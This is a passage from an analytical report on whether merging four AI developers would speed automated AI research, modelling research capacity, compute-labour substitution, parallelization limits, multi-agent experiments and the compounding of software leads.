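At σ = 0.61, halving the share of tasks that only humans can do multiplies this ceiling by 5.9. The table gives research capacity as a multiple of what the human staff would achieve alone.

| AI labour relative to human labour | Model that can do half the tasks | Model that can do 80% of the tasks |
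|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 9.9 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 32.5 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 52 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 62 |

A project with 100 times as much AI labour as human labour would increase its research capacity by only 6% if it ran ten times as many copies of the weaker model. Switching to the stronger model would multiply that capacity by six.

These results depend heavily on σ, and Tadepalli considers any value from 0 to 0.83 plausible. If σ is 0, the weaker model can at most double the research, and the project already gets that doubling with far fewer copies. If σ is 0.83, the weaker model can multiply research by up to 59 instead of 5.9. Going from 100 to 1,000 times as much AI labour would then raise research capacity from about 12 times to 20 times, which would make more copies quite a good investment.

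### The four projects in this model

Suppose each of the four equal projects has a model that can do half of its research tasks. By the earlier estimate from time horizons, a training run with four times the compute would cut the share of tasks that only humans can do from 50% to about 22%. Suppose also that each copy of the larger model takes twice as much compute to run and is no better at tasks that both models can do. The next table compares the merged project with the combined output of the four separate projects, assuming those four share every result. Research capacity is again a multiple of what all the projects' human researchers would achieve without the models.

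| AI labour relative to human labour, before merging | Four separate projects | Merged project with half as many copies |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 22 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 39 |

When AI labour is scarce, the projects need more of it, and the larger model reduces their output. The merged project does better once AI labour is about five and a half times human labour. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million automated researchers at one company would put developers far beyond that point, if the systems worked at expert level.

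At 100 times, the merged project has about four times the research capacity of the separate projects combined. Across Tadepalli's range for how quickly longer horizons automate research, the advantage ranges from 1.9 to 5.8 times. The larger model is therefore better even at the low end, though it would not be with a smaller improvement in capability.

### Why numbers still matter

Tadepalli built the model to study whether automated research could keep accelerating with fixed compute and a fixed human staff, which he calls a software-driven intelligence explosion. This requires two rates of return to exceed one:

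- Efficiency returns are r, the returns to research effort, applied to efficiency. His estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. He gets it by dividing the growth of efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, by the growth of research staff, about 2.4-fold, with both expressed as logarithms.
- Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research doubles. His estimate is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22, so each doubling of research would raise the ceiling about elevenfold.

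When he varied all the inputs over their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 draws. In another 37%, only capability improved fast enough. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence.

This is evidence against relying on quality alone. If a model can do more tasks but efficiency stays the same, the project has to spread the same AI labour over more work until AI labour becomes the constraint. A merger that leads to larger, costlier models improves capability, which probably already grows fast enough, and may hurt efficiency. But the estimate for efficiency is weak, because Tadepalli averages four sources whose annual rates range from 9% to more than threefold. He says that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about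 whether an explosion occurs.

The model also leaves out training compute and experiment compute, so it cannot show how much a merger would gain by pooling experiments, or whether a shortage of experiments would leave most of the automated researchers idle. It does not cover full automation either, since humans always keep some of the tasks. If an AI system became better than any human at choosing research directions, this would appear in the model only as higher efficiency on that task.

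Checking results is one task humans still do, and extra copies can make the backlog worse. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), groups of agents produced results faster than the researchers could judge whether they were correct, new or useful. The paper cites a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent over a quarter of that time checking its output.

### Open problems as a test

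Tadepalli assumes a sharp boundary between tasks a model can do and tasks it can't. Mathematics is a good place to look for one, because a proof checker can determine whether an attempt has succeeded. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five models on 68 conjectures connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unresolved in August 2026. Bloom chose conjectures he considered difficult and interesting. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for proofs that software can check.

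A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the supporting software. Across all attempts it resolved five:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
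| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Extra attempts and larger budgets helped Astra resolve the last three conjectures, but it made 172 attempts at 56 others without resolving any. Its average chance of success on those 56 is probably below 2% per attempt, though it could be higher on a few and zero on the rest. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the original run.

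The benchmark shows a large difference between models at a fixed budget, but it doesn't show that the weaker ones would still fail with more attempts. Astra resolved conjectures 74 and 126 every time, while the other four models failed in all eight of their attempts at these two. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, eight failures would still happen 43% of the time. With that 10% chance, 22 attempts at a conjecture would give a 90% chance of a proof and cost at most $6,600.

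In other cases, weaker models have succeeded after a stronger one showed that a problem was solvable. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that after two people got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and the ordinary GPT-5.4 could also solve it at least some of the time. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Sol and Fable later proved one of Astra's ten results through ordinary chat interfaces. The weaker models could do the mathematics, but someone had to choose the right problem for them, which is part of research taste.

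Some failures may also come from requiring a formal proof, because a model can find the right argument and still run out of money before it finishes formalizing it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes another Erdős problem for which an OpenAI model wrote an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on an existing result that was not yet in Lean's library.

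By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were in OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. So the set of solvable problems grew considerably in two months. But none of this isolates the effect of training compute, because Astra differs from the other models in more than size.

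### How crowding reduces the value of numbers

Tadepalli allows for duplicated work by applying the parallel-research exponent λ to research capacity R as a whole, so the pace of progress at a given level of technology is proportional to R^λ. The merged project has four times the research capacity of the separate projects combined, which would make progress 2.6 times as fast if λ is 0.7 but only twice as fast if λ is 0.5.

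This equation discounts better researchers as much as additional ones, which seems too harsh. Two copies may test the same idea, but this duplication doesn't arise when a single copy chooses better ideas. In the AI Futures Model, crowding reduces the value of additional labour, but research taste multiplies the result in full. Treating research taste this way favours the larger model. If λ is 0.5 and applies only to the number of copies, halving that number lowers the pace by 29%, so each larger copy has to be 1.4 times as good as a smaller one to break even, instead of twice as good.

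Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that at any moment there is a ceiling on how much research effort can usefully run in parallel. A low λ doesn't impose this ceiling, because a project could still reach any speed with enough researchers, which he considers implausible. He imagines a robot factory that hires engineers to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

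Trammell gives two reasons for such a ceiling in AI research. Some steps in training runs and experiments have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to avoid overlapping plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work. He calls anything that raises the ceiling, such as software that coordinates teams of agents, "parallelization technology". Useful research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort that this technology can absorb.

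What happens after full automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

1. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, it never matters, and the usual models are right.
2. If it rises more slowly than the supply but faster than the technological frontier, progress still accelerates without limit, but more slowly.
3. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but does not keep raising it.

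Trammell thinks that the ceiling has rarely been the main constraint, and that automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and logs. But he worries that their number could grow far faster than anyone learns to organise them. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) similarly argues that extra money speeds up a crash programme to build advanced AI much more when there are several approaches to try in parallel than when each problem depends on the solution to the last.

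A low ceiling on how many automated researchers one project can usefully employ would change the case for merging. Suppose the ceiling is a million and each of the four projects already has a million. The merged project would have no useful work for three million copies, so it could use their inference compute for a larger model and still run all the copies it can coordinate. The merger's research gain would then come mainly from better researchers and more experiments.

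### Several agents on one problem

Trammell proposes to measure the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to improve the training of a small language model. The fixed time matters because improvements also get harder to find as work continues, and the experiment has to separate that effect from crowding. Several teams have since tried similar experiments with a few agents.

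*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to spend the same amount of money. In the first, one agent worked in a single long session. In the second, four agents worked independently. In the third, four agents saw each other's solutions and restarted three times, keeping only the best solution found so far. All the agents used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The table gives averages over three runs.

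| Task | One agent | Four independent agents | Four sharing agents with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest (score, higher is better) | 795,000 | 964,000 | 1,103,000 |
| Speeding up code for a simulated chip (cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Algorithm design (score, higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Training a small language model (loss, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

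Splitting the budget among independent agents helped on three tasks, but not on model training, the task closest to AI research. Agents made smaller changes and reasoned less as a session grew longer. This may explain the gains, since four short sessions could do better than one long one even if the agents explored nothing new. When Tan and colleagues let a stalled team continue on the contest problem, its result improved by 1.4%. Restarting the team from its best solution improved the result by 9.2% at about 60% of the cost, so the plateau came largely from how the agents worked.

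*AutoScientists* (2026) found a clearer benefit on language-model training. Agents organised into teams for architecture, training schedule and optimiser (the rule for updating parameters) reached a given loss in 34 experiments, compared with 65 for a single agent. In another comparison, the single agent found no improvement in 100 experiments and never proposed the change that gave the teams their first improvement. The division into teams may explain why this result differs from that of Tan and colleagues, although *AutoScientists* counts experiments rather than total resources used.

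Agents that share results can still duplicate work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) examines a run in which four agents shared notes while rewriting a software library in assembly language. Within 13 minutes, two of them had each built the same two features, and the second versions did not improve the best score. The first duplication happened before either agent could see the other's attempt. The second happened even though one agent had announced its plan, because the other would have had to reread the right note to see it.

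In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared experience and had specialised roles produced code for graphics chips that ran with 1.9% to 27.5% less delay than the code of independent agents, across seven combinations of task and model. Compared with agents that shared experience but had no roles, the reduction was 1.3% to 33.9%. The second range has a higher maximum, so sharing without roles must have been worse than working independently in at least one case. One possible reason is that agents that read each other's solutions start to propose the same ideas.

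In *Athanor* (2026), four agents working on post-training all adopted the same public dataset within an hour. This may have been the right choice, since the alternatives they tried later scored lower. The agents also made good use of each other's work, and every new best result after hour 21 combined training by several of them.

Work that comes in separate parts is easier to share out. *Agent Hunt* (2026) had four agents write formal proofs, with bounties for completed theorems. The agents worked mostly in different areas of mathematics and produced about 39,000 lines a day. In *ENPIRE* (2026), where each agent had its own robot, larger groups of agents found a successful control method much sooner. Each new agent also added equipment for experiments, as each project would in a merger.

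Most of these experiments involved four agents, so they are weak evidence about a ceiling at thousands or millions of agents. They suggest that the benefit of extra copies depends on how a project organises them. A merged project would need better coordination than each of the four projects has now, or it would lose part of the benefit of having more copies.

### Secret projects and different models

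If the four projects stay separate and keep their findings secret, they have no way to avoid repeating each other's work. How much they repeat depends on how similar their choices are. Suppose a field has a fixed number of equally useful ideas, and each project can test a certain share of them. The table shows the share that at least one project tests.

| Tested by each project | Merged project, no repeats | Four secret projects choosing at random | Four secret projects choosing in the same order |
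|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 19% | 5% |
| 10% | 40% | 34% | 10% |
| 25% | 100% | 68% | 25% |

If the projects choose ideas at random, they lose little to duplication while many ideas remain untested. If they all start with the most obvious ideas, three quarters of the work is repetition. In a race, even choosing at random is bad for the separate projects, because each knows only its own results.

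Projects that use different models may make different choices. Trammell observes that copies of one present-day model have highly correlated biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that Astra produced twelve solutions to the three conjectures it resolved more than once, and on a first inspection Adamczewski and Bloom found seven distinct arguments among them. So copies of the same model vary, but they often arrive at the same idea.

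Similar errors also limit how much a project gains by asking many copies of a model for their judgement. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a million copies' opinions is only as good as averaging two independent ones. Averaging many copies of each of four models would be as good as 3.2 independent opinions, if the correlation were 0.5 between copies of the same model and 0.25 between copies of different models. These correlations are illustrative, and the real ones could be much higher, since developers train on much the same public text.

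Somebody has to consult all four models to get this benefit. Secret projects can't consult one another's models, so each remains limited by its own model's biases, although the field as a whole is more likely to include one project that tries the right idea. The merged project could keep all four models and consult each, but it would have to divide its inference compute among them, and its single large run would not add to the variety. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to use fine-tuning and continued learning to make copies of a model differ more than human researchers do. The merged project could then have both one large model and several different points of view.

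Variety would be especially valuable if different models could do different tasks. Suppose each of the four models can do half of the research tasks, but together they can do 60%. At σ = 0.61, sharing access to the models would raise the ceiling on research capacity from 5.9 to 10.5 times the human-only level, without any larger training run. *FrontierMath Erdős* found no sign of this among the models it tested, because the other four models resolved nothing that Astra missed.

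## Experiments that need frontier-scale compute

Better researchers and more copies both produce ideas, but reasoning alone rarely settles whether a change to a training method will improve a large model. Testing the change means training one model with it and one without it, which takes experiment compute. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Most named the running time of experiments as the main limit on faster progress, and one described a backlog of experiments waiting to run.

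How much the need for frontier-scale compute limits a project depends on whether small experiments predict what works in a large run. With the compute of one final run, a project can test 1,000 ideas using a thousandth of that compute each, but only ten using a tenth each. Many copies of an automated researcher can work at once if the small tests are reliable, but most have to wait for compute if only the large ones are.

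### Can labour replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far more research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. They combine the two in a formula like the one Tadepalli uses for research tasks:

research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experiment compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. σ describes substitution between compute and labour, not between tasks. If σ is above one, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below one, the available compute limits research effort however much labour is added. If σ is zero, the scarcer input determines research effort, and adding more of the other has no effect.

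They inferred σ from what companies bought. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants to do its research at the lowest cost buys more compute per employee, and σ determines how much more:

ln(K / H) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant

H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a business database and compute prices from GPU rental rates. They took wages from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites.

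This baseline version gives a σ of 2.58. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as they would if compute could replace labour.

The second version assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the frontier training run. It replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. This number is the company's research compute divided by its training compute, multiplied by a constant x. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, x is 1,000. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, because training runs grew faster than the price of computing fell. Companies still spent a growing share of their spending on experiments, which suggests that labour could not replace them. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically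 indistinguishable from zero.

Suppose a project starts with one unit of labour and one of experiment compute, and γ is one half. It could add copies until it has 100 units of labour, still with one unit of compute, or it could expand to 25 units of labour and four of compute. The table shows how research effort in each case, as a multiple of the starting level, depends on σ.

| σ | 100 units of labour, 1 of compute | 25 units of labour, 4 of compute |
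|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (baseline estimate) | 35 | 13 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 9 |
| 0 (near-frontier estimate, rounded) | 1 | 4 |

With the baseline estimate, the project with many copies does almost three times as much research as the other. With the second, its 99 extra units of labour add no research. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, unlimited labour could multiply research effort by at most 32.

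In the second version, merging the four projects may not relieve the shortage at all. The merged project has four times the experiment compute, but if it also makes the final run four times larger, each near-frontier experiment takes four times as much compute. It can then run only as many of these experiments as each separate project could before. It can run four times as many only if it keeps the final run at its old size.

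### What the estimates leave open

The estimates of 2.58 and −0.10 differ because they come from different models. Random error is too small to explain the gap, since the standard errors are about 0.66 and 0.42 even after allowing for noise in the data. Each model has a serious weakness. If the baseline were right, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, but doing so lowered it from 2.58 to −0.10.

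The assumption that research compute was always a third of training compute is a bigger problem for the second version. It makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the data, although this number is one of the two inputs whose effects Whitfill and Wu want to measure. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which partly explains why the second version fits the data almost perfectly.

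The ratio of one third is probably far too low, judging by Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. A constant error would not affect σ, but both estimates could be wrong if the true ratio changed a lot over the years. The method also assumes companies can hire staff and buy chips freely at the going price. In practice, some compute has come through investment deals, and a fast-growing company can train and manage only so many new employees at a time.

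Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They say it is still unclear whether the need for experiment compute rises with the size of training runs. The best test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. A company could instead vary the amount of AI labour, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

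Existing guesses only partly answer that question. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, who thought its Gemini programme might go five times faster with ten times the compute. His guess shows how much he valued compute, but not whether extra labour could have replaced it. The formula gives a similar speed-up of 4.6 times for ten times the compute, even with the baseline σ of 2.58.

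In Forethought's interviews, five researchers imagined replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that worked 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour, with separate compute to run them. They guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. With γ at one half, the formula gives a speed-up of about 300 times at the baseline σ and none at a σ of zero. The guesses fit σ values from 0.5 to about 0.93. Crowding complicates this, because a parallel-research exponent of 0.5 would cut the 300 to 17. The guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that the truth lies between the two estimates, and that compute limits the gain from extra copies but doesn't eliminate it.

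### Which improvements depend on scale

The second version is more plausible if important improvements work only in large models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), a literature review with small tests by Josephson's team at the University of Chicago's XLab, separates improvements that help at every size from those that help only at large scale. The team measured several improvements on a model with about 165 million parameters. Three that help at every size together gave the same loss with about 3.5 times less compute. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), which describes this work, Josephson cites savings of 10 to 50 times at large scale for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. He attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gains to improvements that depend on scale.

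The experiments do not establish that figure. The team tested only one model size and relied partly on the literature to decide which improvements depend on scale. Nearly all the scale-dependent improvements it found were the transformer and its derivatives, so the conclusion rests largely on one invention. One of those derivatives, multi-query attention, shows how researchers can overlook an improvement. It saves memory, which hardly mattered in the small models researchers first tested it on in 2019 but became valuable as models grew.

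Josephson's other example is DeepSeek-V3. Its training took 2.8 million GPU hours, about an eleventh of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and ran on less powerful chips. He argues that DeepSeek's most helpful methods work best at scale. If so, a developer with much less compute than its rivals could still run experiments large enough to develop such methods.

The MIT paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested dependence on scale more directly by training networks of several sizes. An LSTM, the main type of language network before the transformer, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly easy target loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the size of typical notable models in 2023, the paper estimates that switching to the transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352.

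Together, the improvements in the study reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3,360 at that size, but by less than 100 in small models. Measured in logarithms, 88% of the larger reduction comes from two changes whose benefit depends on scale: the transformer, and the balance between network size and amount of training text that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced. The largest network the team trained had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models are long extrapolations. The study covers nothing after 2023.

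These results don't show that a project needs frontier-scale experiments to find such improvements. The transformer was already far ahead in the smaller comparison, and its advantage grew as the target became harder. A project limited to small runs would have chosen the right design and could have guessed that the gap would widen. Four later changes to the transformer gave nearly the same proportional saving at every size, so small experiments were enough to find them.

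The balance between network size and the amount of training text is a more worrying case. An earlier rule, which Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, was close to the best choice at the sizes they had tested, but following it wasted more and more compute in larger runs. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models tested and partly to the analysis, which left some parameters out of the count. More careful analysis might therefore have avoided some of the waste without larger experiments.

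Some methods may give no useful signal in small models. One researcher Forethought interviewed mentioned reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, in which case extrapolating from small models would not have revealed its value.

### How far small runs can predict large ones

Developers can reduce the problem by testing a change at several model sizes and following the trend. In the DiLoCo experiments, for example, the penalty for splitting a run among several sites shrank as models grew, so a test at only the smallest size would have overstated the penalty for larger models. Trends can also mislead, because some changes that help small models harm large ones. Developers therefore repeat promising tests at larger sizes before putting a change into the final run.

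Davidson argues that experiments may be able to use an ever smaller fraction of a company's compute. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments over time. He reasons that if near-frontier experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

Josephson replies that the experiments large companies call small have grown, and now use dozens or hundreds of advanced GPUs. These runs may be large enough to reveal gains that depend on scale, but few outsiders can afford them. The MIT results also weaken Davidson's argument, because larger runs may have kept measured progress steady even as new discoveries became rarer.

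Automated researchers might also learn to predict the results of large runs from smaller tests than people need. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, this would raise x, which they treat as fixed. If x rose tenfold, a project could run ten times as many useful experiments with the same chips. Better judgement would then relieve the shortage of compute in a way that adding more copies of the same researchers would not.

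### Whether equally good researchers are worth running

If experiments are scarce, a project gains more from choosing them well than from having more ideas to test. An early 2025 article in Inference Magazine takes this to an extreme. It guesses that a developer uses about 60% of its compute to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. Running automated researchers would take compute away from experiments, and human researchers already have more ideas than they can test. The article therefore concludes that a company should run "zero copies" of an automated researcher whose ideas are only as good as the best human's, because the copies would use up compute without improving what the company tests.

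That conclusion depends on how much compute the copies use and what they do with it. If a project moves a share s of its experiment compute to running copies, the remaining experiments must become 1/(1−s) times as valuable to make up for the loss.

| Share of experiment compute moved to copies | Improvement needed in the remaining experiments |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 100% |

Copies of an AI model can improve experiments slightly without having better ideas than people. The researchers Forethought interviewed suggested that abundant AI labour could remove subtle bugs, watch experiments constantly and stop unpromising ones early. They disagreed about how much this would save. But a project that spends 1% of its experiment compute on such work needs only a very small improvement to gain overall, so in most cases the best share is above zero.

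Developers' choices support this. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less and may still be modest, but OpenAI evidently thought more AI coding was worth the compute.

The weaker claim, that numbers lose their value before judgement does, has some direct support. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People who had contributed to the same effort estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Each experiment was small, so a shortage of frontier-scale compute cannot have been the reason.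 The agents may have used up the easy improvements and lacked the research taste to find harder ones. METR based the agents' curve on a single run, so the exact plateau is uncertain.

Scarce experiments therefore strengthen the case for a better automated researcher, which the merged project hopes to get from its larger run. But they also strengthen the case for keeping the old run size, which would let the project run more near-frontier experiments. Suppose these experiments are the only limit, λ is 0.5, and the larger model has 1.5 times the research taste, as in the AI Futures Model when each doubling of compute adds half a standard deviation. If the merged project enlarges its run, it has only as many near-frontier experiments as one separate project and progresses 1.5 times as fast. If it keeps the old run size, it has four times as many and progresses twice as fast. Under these assumptions,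 the larger run gives faster progress only if it more than doubles research taste.

### Aiming for a smaller run

A separate project can also aim for a final run a quarter as large, which lets it run four times as many experiments near that size. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has proposed this strategy in defence of a thought experiment about three companies with the same total compute. In the table, an H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and AutomatedCorp is a company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in one year.

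| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of researchers | Median at a leading company | Typical of a leading company | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Years of researchers' work | 15 | 4,000 | 10 million |

SlowCorp would presumably achieve much less than NormalCorp with the same compute, because its staff would have almost no time to plan experiments or learn from them. Greenblatt argues that if losing so much labour slows research greatly, gaining far more of it should speed research up greatly. This does not necessarily follow, because NormalCorp could have just the right balance, with SlowCorp short of labour and AutomatedCorp short of compute. SlowCorp might also do badly mainly because today's methods suit today's balance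 of labour and compute, and a company that had always worked under SlowCorp's conditions might do better.

Greenblatt finds it unlikely that companies happen to be at such a balance. Research compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012, much faster than the number of researchers, and progress continued throughout. But if near-frontier experiments are the input that matters, this history is much weaker evidence, since their number did not grow with total compute. Aiming for a smaller training run answers this objection. Greenblatt suggests, for example, that AutomatedCorp could aim for a run of about 10^25 operations, giving up perhaps a factor of 1,000 in training compute. By his estimate, making up the difference would take a little over four years of algorithmic progress at the present pace. The capability scale of Ho and colleagues gives almost the same figure.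 If automated researchers worked ten times as fast as today's field, they could make it up in about five months.

On the earlier trends, a target a quarter the size initially sets one of the four separate projects back by about four or five months of capability. Running four times as many near-target experiments would double its pace of software progress if λ is 0.5 and experiments are the only limit. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress from threefold to tenfold a year. At threefold, the project would need about 15 months to catch up with an equal project that kept the full-size run, and at tenfold, about seven months. Both figures are optimistic because they don't account for new ideas getting harder to find.

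The target also cannot be arbitrarily small. A project whose models are too weak to benefit from human feedback, or to reason through a long problem, cannot develop methods that depend on those abilities. Its automated researchers may be unable to do some research tasks. Methods developed for small runs may also save less compute in a later large run.

The strategy also does not remove the advantage of pooling compute for experiments, because the merged project can run four times as many experiments as a single project at any given target size. A single project can use the strategy to progress faster than the merged one only if the merged project chooses a much larger run.

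## Whether a lead in quality grows over generations

A merged project may do research faster than a separate one because its automated researcher is better, or because it can run more copies of it or more experiments. The argument for pooling works only if this advantage also carries over to later generations of models and compounds. How much it compounds depends on how long the merged project keeps its advantage and how much harder each software improvement is to find than the last.

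### The law of software progress

Most models of automated research use a formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in general:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the software level, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and R is research input, the amount of research going on at one time. λ is the parallel-research exponent. β describes how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. If β is one and research input stays the same, a project whose software is twice as good improves it half as fast in percentage terms. δ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

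While people do the research, R does not depend on A, but once AI systems do all of it, R rises with A. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* therefore sets research input equal to compute times the software level. To compare projects that train models of different sizes, it helps to add a term for the size of the run:

R = q × K × A

K is the compute that runs the researchers. q is how much research a project gets from each unit of that compute, relative to a project with equally good software and an ordinary training run. Putting this into the law gives

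dA/dt = δ × (qK)^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate of software now rises with A if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. Each time software doubles, the time needed for the next doubling is multiplied by 2^(β−λ), so the doublings get shorter only if r is above one.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough to run two copies on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, because the work triples each time while the number of copies only doubles. This corresponds to an r of 0.63. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1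 months, and r is 1.7. In that case, any number of doublings would fit into eight months. No real project could improve its software without limit in that time, so the law can hold only over a certain range.

### What a head start is worth

The results for leaders and followers below are this report's own calculations from this law, not published findings. They assume that the follower learns nothing from the leader. In practice, imitation would reduce the lead.

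Suppose two projects have the same compute and train models of the same size, but one reaches a certain software level six months before the other. The law does not depend on the date, so the follower passes through the same levels at the same speed and stays six months behind, whatever the value of r.

The ratio of their software levels does depend on r. In the table, λ is 0.5 and each project needs a year for its first fourfold improvement in software. Time is measured from when the follower starts.

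| r | Leader's software relative to the follower's, at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1.2 | 2.0 times | 2.1 times | 2.4 times |
| 1.9 | 1.9 times | 2.5 times | 5.0 times |

So a head start compounds only if r is above one, and only in the sense that the gap in capability widens. At 1.2 it widens slowly. How much this matters depends on what the projects compete for. In every row, a follower that wants to sell a model of a given quality can do so six months after the leader. But if it has to defend its computers against the leader's models, it is much worse off in the last row.

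### What a lasting advantage is worth

Suppose that one project has m times the research input of the other at every software level, because it has more compute, trains larger models, or both. The term (qK)^λ is then m^λ times as large. At any given level, improvements are equally hard for both projects, but the project with the advantage makes them m^λ times as fast. It therefore reaches every level in 1/m^λ of the time, whatever the value of r.

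With λ at 0.5, a fourfold advantage halves the time to every level, and an eightfold advantage cuts it by a factor of 2.8. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40, at which a fourfold advantage would cut the time by a factor of seven. The time saved by a lasting advantage therefore depends heavily on λ, which is at least as uncertain as r.

The follower's lag now grows. With a fourfold advantage and a λ of 0.5, the leader is one year ahead at a level that takes the follower two years, and two years ahead at a level that takes it four. The ratio of software levels also grows at first, and r determines where it ends up. If r is one, the ratio grows exponentially. If r is above one, it grows faster still. If r is below one, both projects slow down and the ratio approaches

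m^(r/(1−r))

For a fourfold advantage, that limit is 4 at an r of 0.5 and about 25 at an r of 0.7. Writers on automated research have mostly argued about whether r is above one, because that determines whether progress explodes. This threshold matters less for pooling, because a project that keeps a large advantage in research input will see its lead, measured in time, grow even if progress is slowing.

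### Three generations of the four projects

A single large run raises q for a while. A permanently larger budget raises K, and it also keeps q high if the project uses it to make every run larger. The difference shows when the four equal projects go through three generations, each of which improves software fourfold.

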